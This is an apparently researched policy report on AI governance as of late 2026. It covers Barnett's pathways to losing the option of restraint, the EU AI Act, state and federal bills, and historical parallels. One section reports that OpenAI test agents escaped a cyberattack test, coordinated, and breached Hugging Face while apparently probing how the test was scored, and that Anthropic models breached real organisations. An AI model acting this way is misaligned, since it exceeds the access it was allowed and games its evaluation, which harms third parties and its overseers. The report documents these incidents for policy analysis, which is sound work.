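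Herrera suggests that AI use is hard to reverse when people have organised their work around a system so thoroughly that replacing it would cause serious disruption. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can switch to another in minutes, but a bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around one company's model can't. The Bank of England pointed to recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single supplier. By Herrera's test, reliance on AI still looks shallow in most firms, though it is growing.

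### AI that helps to build its successors

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it added to its own systems in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It later estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The second estimate needs outside confirmation because Anthropic used its own models to make it.

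One independent test had less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

A developer could in principle go back to human programmers, but if it did so alone, it would probably fall behind its rivals without slowing them much. Relying on AI for programming may therefore quickly become hard to reverse, even though no law or contract requires it.

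### Safety policies that companies write themselves

Developers themselves write most of the working safety rules for the most capable models. Their policies name dangerous abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, and describe what the developer will do when a model gains them.

Companies can change these policies at any time. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's own framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, while restricting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Voluntary rules do sometimes restrain companies, though. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer.

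In principle, this is the easiest of the six defaults to change. It would become much harder to change if lawmakers adopted the companies' documents as the legal standard, because regulators would then be enforcing rules the industry wrote.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. *The Closing Window*, which he published in August 2026, addresses the narrower question of whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they later decided they had to.

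The answer depends on what restraint involves. Barnett assumes an international regime with four main parts:

- governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing;
- they move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors monitor, and track new chips from the factory;
- they restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on training powerful models with less computing;
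- each country checks that the others comply.

Under the regime, people could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. He uses that term for models that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. The regime concentrates on training because a model that takes 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

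Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | |
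| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence; countries refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

More efficient algorithms fall in the first group because people can't unlearn a better method once it has spread. Estimates suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slow rate, it would take about 11,000 chips two years from now and about 400 in five years. At the fast rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years, and inspectors would have little hope of finding them.

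Losing track of existing chips would be difficult to reverse, though a determined government could still search for hidden facilities. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes it easier to count. But smugglers move chips without records, armies may keep theirs secret, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Barnett suggests building chips that report their location and encouraging small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips.

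Barnett treats a country's refusal to allow inspection as reversible, because leaders can change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other. He doubts that today's leaders would accept similar checks on AI, but thinks they might if they feared that an AI race would end in catastrophe.

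These grades are one author's judgements and are not based on measurements. They also depend on the regime he chose. He accepts that his analysis is less relevant to governments that would settle for weaker assurance, such as rules on liability or reporting.

The "reversible" grade can also mislead. Barnett marks which pathways can lead to others, and eight of the other fourteen, including refusal of inspection, can directly cause somebody to develop a dangerous model. A country could reverse its refusal a few years later and still be unable to undo what happened in the meantime. Barnett's grade for company influence also seems optimistic, given how hard the American radio networks became to challenge.

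### Fast capability and slow adoption

METR, an American research organisation, estimates how long a task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview three years later. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have each estimated that the length doubles about every four months, although the institute used an 80% success rate.

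If 16 hours doubled every four months, it would reach 128 hours (about three working weeks) after one year and about 1,000 hours (half a working year) after two. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued.

The developers expect it to. Anthropic said in June that in 2027 AI might do tasks that take a person weeks, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them. The forecasts could be advertising, since AI companies benefit from making their products sound powerful, but a call to slow down is harder to dismiss that way.

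The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a much calmer conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include important ones such as electricity and the internet. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products people build with it, such as an AI code editor, and from the spread of those products. People then have to start using the product and eventually adapt how they work. Each of these stages takes its own time.

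In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do, because organisations and regulators move slowly. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they think existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out that this argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, agrees with them about adoption and finds the way people are taking up generative AI boringly ordinary.

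Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fast view by arguing that a model's test scores are weak evidence that anyone can use it for real work. The McKinsey survey supports them. Supporters of the fast view can respond that AI could become dangerous without spreading through the whole economy. AI companies can adopt it for their own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers, and Anthropic's figures suggest that they are doing so. Only one of Barnett's 15 pathways, society's dependence on AI, clearly requires widespread adoption.

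theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything that people can do. That matters most for jobs. For governance, it is also important how early defaults form, and they can form long before most people use a technology, as the default of online tracking did. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, institutions may have much less time than decades.

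Public reaction could change either timetable. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI may cause serious social conflict before such AI exists.

### What can be left until later

William MacAskill and Finn Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), consider an argument for postponing most of this work. An intelligence explosion is very rapid improvement in AI caused by AI speeding up AI research. Suppose it produces a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. According to the argument, other problems won't matter if the superintelligence escapes human control, and it can help solve them if it does what people want, so the only thing to work on now is keeping it under control.

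They accept this for some problems. There is little point in spending heavily on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late.

Other problems may arrive before AI can help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, for example, and then control the more capable systems that come later. Some opportunities to act also close early. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and better AI would not necessarily speed this up much. Rules that governments make now for autonomous weapons could influence how many they build later.

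The United States and China may also find it easier to make a deal while neither knows which of them will lead. Each could promise the other a share of the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the benefits is worth the same on average as a one-in-five chance of getting them all, but a country that would be very rich with 20% should prefer the guarantee. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promises credible would be very challenging.

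Their case for urgency is weaker if no intelligence explosion is coming soon. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preparing despite uncertainty the grand challenges of ai*, argues that the same problems would appear anyway, in a milder but still dangerous form.

### How long is the window?

Choices about general AI become hard to reverse at different times, and at least one already has, since nobody can recall the models that developers have published. If the developers' forecasts are right, the chance to control how AI automates AI research could be gone by about 2028. The chance to track chips should last longer, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and new manufacturing methods usually take decades to mature. Financial commitments already run into the early 2030s. Dependence on AI in workplaces and public services will probably take longest to become hard to reverse,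 and Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is plausible there.

If a government started in December 2026, took four years to build an institution and needed two more to make it effective, the institution would be ready at the end of 2032. That is probably early enough to influence how hospitals and schools come to depend on AI, but on the fast view it is four years too late for automated research.

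These dates are rough, and Barnett warns that governments may pass a point of no return without recognising it. He therefore recommends starting now with measures that keep restraint possible at relatively low cost, such as locating chips and requiring developers to report what their models can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear trigger for stronger action, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each improvement may look too modest to justify a response. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August measures something slightly different, but it suggests governments would have to agree on a trigger soon.

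## General AI: the governing institutions built so far

By December 2026, developers of general AI could face legal penalties in Europe and California, but the American federal government still relied mostly on their promises. The European Commission proposed its law more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the newest American proposals are responses to what AI agents did in the summer of 2026.

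### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to create one set of rules for the whole European market. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. A program that screened job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk, so its maker would have to test it and keep records. But the draft hardly covered general-purpose models, which have no single use. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU scrambled to fix this in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared.

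The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

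The duties took effect a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and, as a last resort, take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
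| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | 2 years 8 months |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | 5 years |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | 5 years 8 months |

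The last two dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally set. The Commission had asked for more time partly because the technical standards companies would need were late. According to the National Law Review, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk uses would have started.

The EU had an enforceable law three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, which is quick compared with the decades it took for railways. It probably saved time by adding a chapter to a bill it was already negotiating. But the 2021 draft also shows that an early start helps little if the technology then changes. The rules on high-risk uses, which Europe began earliest, will now apply last. The AI Office has had its powers over models for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will use them.

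### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill and asked for the expert advice that became the California report. In September 2025 California enacted a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that the law requires each large developer to write, publish and carry out a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must describe the company's internal controls, outside assessments and protections for unreleased models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

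SB 53 therefore makes voluntary safety policies compulsory but leaves most of their content to the companies. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own plan but can't yet require a better one.

Other states have followed. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

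The laws may matter outside these states, because a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California applies its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The thresholds for catastrophic risk have already spread. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, used almost the same ones, 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, and so did a draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress. No one has shown that these are the right numbers, but each new law that adopts them makes them harder to change.

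A 2025 budget bill in Congress would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The White House accord

Federal policy has been mostly voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. The order told agencies to design a scheme under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

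On 29 September the heads of five frontier developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who called it morally binding. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, work with outside auditors, and set up internal safety teams overseen by an independent committee.

A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. This White House group is under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) notes that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

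The Force has since set deadlines for the promises. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that companies are to have their internal teams and external auditors in place by 31 December 2026. The oversight committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and will judge whether companies are keeping to the accord. Nobody can fine a company that misses either date. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client.

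The federal government does have one strong compulsory power over AI, control of chip exports, but it has used it unevenly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In November, the department tightened its rules on Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad, amid allegations that a large Nvidia customer in Singapore had helped restricted chips reach China.

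### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside the test, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

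No one died, and the damage was small compared with the thresholds in the new laws. But the incidents gave politicians examples to cite. Senator Adam Schiff of California, for example, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors inside AI companies, and described agents that escape their developers' control as a warning of worse to come. In September, Newsom ordered a review of California's laws.

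The fastest response came from two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their largest systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

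However, the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might not have applied to the event that inspired it. This is easy to fix while the bill is a draft, but an unclear clause that Congress had enacted hampered the Interstate Commerce Commission for nineteen years.

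The political shift also began before the attack. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates it to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking abilities. Trump administration officials, who had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, then began to take them seriously. The June executive order and a 270-page House draft called the Great American AI Act both came before the attack.

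In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing of AI before release. Developers who ignored their rules would have had to pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies sent a letter asking the government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The office of Rep. Whitesides presents a bill to track AI that improves itself as a direct response to that letter.

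The incidents seem to have made these proposals more urgent and easier to defend, although most of the basic ideas already existed. In California, the incidents probably also widened the options. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) cites dozens of escapes from testing as the background to the recommendations Newsom published on 18 November. The recommendations would have the state set safety standards itself, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI. They would fill the main gap in SB 53, but most still need legislation.

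### The November elections

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 gave the Democrats control of both houses from January. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was one of several reasons. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

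Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a simple majority would not be enough to pass a strong AI law. The Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60, and the podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks they could probably find them for an AI bill. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 members of the House. Even if all the Democrats voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

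Wiblin wants much stricter rules than Congress is considering, so he has reason to look for ways round the veto, but the ones he describes are ordinary politics. Congress can question company staff under oath, and it can attach provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. It could also use such a bill to fund a larger federal AI agency.

The elections seem to have had their clearest effect on the dispute over state laws. In July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that kept stricter state laws in place. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes. Trahan's revision came two weeks after the elections and four months after the attack on Hugging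 Face, which suggests that the new majority influenced it more than the attack did.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in early December on what a final law should contain or who should write it. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

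### Three federal bills

Three proposals stood out by then. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Trahan had her revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

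| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Standard a model must meet | Safety standards set by the government | Approval before release | No binding federal standard |
| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can stop a release | Regulator can refuse approval | Government can block a dangerous model |

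MONITOR's licences would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's existing practice official. If so, the practice has moved far from the June order, which ruled out compulsory approval.

SAFE is the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small federal body that now tests models by agreement. SAFE would let it limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or how much computing and other resources go into them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, in effect letting it ban fully automated AI research. Most voluntary testing takes place just before a finished model is released. SAFE's evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, including to help build their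 successors.

The sponsors still describe SAFE as unfinished. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes planned fines for violations and a "floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, and quotes Beyer as still asking experts for comments.

Companies are writing proposals too. Early in November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the private draft that Anthropic had sent to Congress. Under it, only the Commerce Department could have acted against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would therefore have depended on the courts much as the Interstate Commerce Commission did before 1906. It would have had to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, which it might have struggled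 to do for any of the summer's incidents.

On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline that went further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he supported giving the government authority to block unsafe models, and possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. He still opposed a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

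### Eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the three bills but that its timing is a serious problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after the bill became law.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute estimate that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold (4.5 doublings) in the eighteen months between the bill passing and most of its rules beginning. If the best model could complete a 16-hour task half the time when the bill passed, its successors could complete tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, at the same success rate when most of the rules began.

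That calculation assumes that the pace stays the same for 18 months and that no company pauses. At one doubling every seven months, roughly the average METR found for 2019 to 2025, the increase would be only sixfold. The calculation also leaves out the time Congress needs to pass the bill. If that took a year, the wait would be 30 months, or 7.5 doublings at the faster pace, and the increase would be about 180-fold. Nobody could check a figure like that with METR's current tasks. A model's danger also does not necessarily grow in proportion to how long it can work.

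The delay is not unusual. A regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can apply them, and the EU allowed two years between its Act entering into force and the AI Office gaining the power to enforce the rules on models. Companies may also comply early. But if SAFE became law in June 2027, most of it would not apply until December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

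SAFE's emergency power would reduce the risk in the meantime, though perhaps not by much. The Secretary could stop a model that the government knew was dangerous, but the evaluators best placed to discover the danger would probably not start work until the later provisions took effect. Congress could easily fix this by starting the testing and incident reports before the detailed standards.

### Testing institutes and international talks

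Britain founded the first government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety. The United States set up its own soon afterwards under President Biden. These institutes can build technical knowledge quickly because they don't have to write regulations or defend them in court. But the British one has no legal right to demand access to models, so it relies on developers to give it voluntarily.

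The Commerce Secretary renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it, so a later administration could presumably close it without a vote. The June draft would have given it a legal basis and $100 million a year but kept its standards voluntary.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and a yearly forum for states, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can bind a government or a company. They are closer to the UN Atomic Energy Commission of 1946, which could only make proposals, than to the nuclear inspectors who came later.

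The United States and China have started to talk directly about AI. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It does not limit what either country may build or let either inspect the other's data centres.

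### The four dates

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First public use | 2022 | 2022 |
| Setting of the main default | 2023: developers write their own safety policies | 2023: the same |
| First dedicated institution | 2024: the AI Office | 2024: the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI |
| First institution with power to change the default | August 2026: the AI Office | None at the federal level; California from January 2026, mainly over disclosure |

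The date for the main default is debatable. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first detailed safety policies in 2023, but they have rewritten them since, so the default is not yet firmly set. If California adopted the standards that Newsom's advisers recommend, the companies would have to change their procedures and perhaps delay some models, but they would not have to rebuild their data centres.

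## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives the four dates for each technology. The last two columns count the years until an institution had power over the main default, one from the start of public use and the other from the year the default formed. A negative number means the institution already had that power.

| | First public use | Main default | First dedicated institution | First with power over the default | Years from first use | Years from default |
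|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, US (rates between states) | 1830 | late 1850s | 1869 | 1906 | 76 | almost 50 |
| Electric power, US (rates within a state) | 1879 | from 1907 | 1887 | 1907 | 28 | 0 |
| Radio, US | 1920 | 1928 | 1927 | 1927 | 7 | −1 |
| Radio, Britain | 1922 | 1922 | 1922 | 1904 | −18 | −18 |
| Aviation, international | 1919 | 1919 | 1922 | 1922, technical rules only | 3 | 3 |
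| Aviation, US | 1914 | 1926 | 1926 | 1926 | 12 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | by 1949 | 1946 | 1970, in part | 25 | 21 |
| Power reactors, US | 1957 | mid-1960s | 1946 | 1946 | −11 | about −19 |
| Internet protocols | 1971 | 1983 | 1986 | 1971, lost in 1990 | 0 | −12 |
| Internet names | 1985 | 1998 | 1998 | 1985 | 0 | −13 |
| Internet conduct, EU | 1991 | by 1997 | 1995 | 2018 | 27 | 21 |
| General AI, EU | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | under 4 | 3 |
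| General AI, US | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | none at federal level | 4 so far | 3 so far |

These lags vary so much that an average would mean very little, and they haven't steadily shortened. Americans had a regulator with power over radio after seven years, but Europeans waited 27 years for one that could impose large fines over online tracking.

In seven of the eleven pre-AI rows, an institution had power over the default by the time the default formed. This did not always help people who wanted something different. The Federal Radio Commission used its power to favour commercial networks, and the Atomic Energy Commission backed the reactor design that the navy had already developed. So slow institution-building explains a lot about railways and online tracking, but much less about radio and reactors.

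### Crises and accidents

Some of the cases fit the common claim that governments regulate only after a disaster. Congress acted against the electricity holding companies after Insull's group collapsed, and it reorganised control of American airspace after a series of mid-air collisions. The Radio Act of 1927 followed several months in which stations ignored one another's frequencies.

In most of the other cases, a disaster did not lead to new rules or institutions. Shippers had complained about railway rates for decades before the change in 1906, and no single disaster prompted it. Wisconsin's electricity commission, the BBC, the Paris Convention, ICANN and Europe's privacy law did not depend on an accident either. The deadliest events in any of these histories, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, led to the most ambitious proposal, which failed.

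Crises seem to help most when reform is already under way. Officials were working to reform air traffic control before the Grand Canyon collision, and holding companies before Insull's failed. After the Morris worm, the Pentagon set up a response centre within weeks, but nobody had a plan for an institution that could require safer software.

### Demand from the industry

Electric companies, aircraft makers and American broadcasters all asked for regulation because the alternatives seemed worse to them. Insull feared city ownership and rival franchises, aircraft makers feared that crashes would scare off customers, and broadcasters feared radio interference.

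But the railways opposed the 1906 Act, the holding companies lobbied hard against the 1935 Act, and advertising firms resisted limits on tracking. No private nuclear weapons industry existed to ask for rules, and in 1919 there was barely an international aviation industry. In Britain, the Post Office had to push the radio manufacturers into forming a single company.

Industry support therefore explains what form an institution takes better than when it is created. That support also changes over time. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group, because an industry gains political standing as its market grows. American broadcasters gained that standing between the Acts of 1927 and 1934.

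### An existing model to copy

Having an earlier design to copy probably sped up the building of institutions more than anything else did. States that wanted to regulate electricity could copy their railway commissions, and 33 commissions had authority over electricity by 1915. The Paris Convention reused much of the 1910 draft, and the BBC followed an established British form, the public corporation. National regulation of railway rates had the longest lag, and its designers had no earlier federal commission to copy.

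Regulators can act even faster with powers they already have. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to temporarily block ChatGPT four months after its release.

The internet is the clearest exception. Congress could have imitated several federal commissions in the 1990s, but the government preferred to let companies lead. The nuclear plan of 1946 had no close precedent, but it did not fail for lack of a design. Copying an institution can also carry over a weakness, such as the state commissions' lack of power across state lines.

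### Few owners

A default is easier to reverse when it has fewer owners. The Southern railways changed their gauge together because a cartel could fix a date. The Pentagon had about 250 computers to convert in 1983, and the British government had one broadcasting company to replace. But nobody can set a date for the whole internet to adopt IPv6, and airline ownership rules are hard to change because so many governments have to agree.

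Three of the technologies were hard to change even though a few companies or countries dominated them. Two networks dominated American radio, and reformers still could not change it. One country had nuclear weapons in 1946 and two had them in 1949, yet the owners never agreed to give them up. A few large manufacturers sold most American reactors, and light water remained the standard design.

When there are few owners, they can act together more easily, but they may do so to resist. Ownership of electricity was also concentrated, in holding companies, and Congress succeeded against them only because it was willing to use its legal power to break them up.

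### Common rules and restraint

People agree to common rules more readily when following them brings an immediate benefit. Common rules let a pilot cross a border with one set of certificates, a Southern railway exchange cars with Northern ones, and a computer on the ARPANET reach the others. Radio stations all gained from less interference, although many smaller ones lost airtime.

Agreement is much harder when rules require participants to give something up. At Chicago in 1944, governments agreed on technical standards but not on how to share routes. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk on nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only a partial exception, since the members that gave up the bomb got something in return, including similar promises from their neighbours.

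This explanation works best between countries. Within one country, a legislature can impose restraint on companies that gain nothing from it, as Congress did when it required safer railway couplers in 1893. The explanation also doesn't account for why Congress took until 1906 to control railway rates.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI meets several of the conditions, though mostly for the easier kinds of rule. The incidents of summer 2026 gave politicians a reason to act while bills were already in preparation, which is when crises have helped before. But nobody died, so the pressure may fade. Developers support some federal rules, and Anthropic has drafted its own, but they don't support every limit Congress is considering.

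Lawmakers also have precedents for licensing, inspection and incident reporting. None fits a general-purpose technology closely, as the EU found with the first draft of its AI Act. Frontier models and advanced chip factories have few owners, but models whose weights anyone can download have many.

The last condition is the most worrying. Developers and governments could all benefit from shared ways to report incidents and test models, but limits on training more capable models would require each to hold back when a rival might not. Congress could compel American companies, but it would also have to consider foreign competitors, which were hardly a concern when it regulated railway rates. The history gives more reason to expect agreement on testing and reporting than on the speed of development.

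### The case for slow adoption

An institution set up early has to decide what to do while people still know little about the risks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors that switched can't go back.

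Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster is coming. Each quiet year makes it less likely, so waiting provides information. A sector should switch once

this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss.

In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and, if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Sectors where little could go wrong should adopt the technology first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as people become more confident.

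In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster can, surprisingly, call for slower adoption. Delaying by a year loses only that year's gain, but a sector that can't switch back suffers the damage permanently, and they assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. At the 4% a year they use to discount future gains and losses, a loss that starts at $1 a year is equivalent to losing about $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%.

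Suppose yearly damage in a sector would be three times what the new technology produces, with a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, the sector should switch after 36 years without damage, because switching would then gain about 24% of the old technology's output, against an expected loss of about 23%. If the new one improves by 3.8%, the gain at that point is about 91% but the expected loss is about 195%, so the sector should wait until roughly year 48. Full adoption across the economy takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one.

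These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With a discount rate of 6% instead of 4%, this sector would switch under the same rule after about 25 years in the slower case and 17 in the faster one, which reverses the surprising result. The paper also finds that faster improvement speeds up adoption where damages are small. It assumes society is neutral about risk, and its authors stress that nobody has good estimates of the main quantities.

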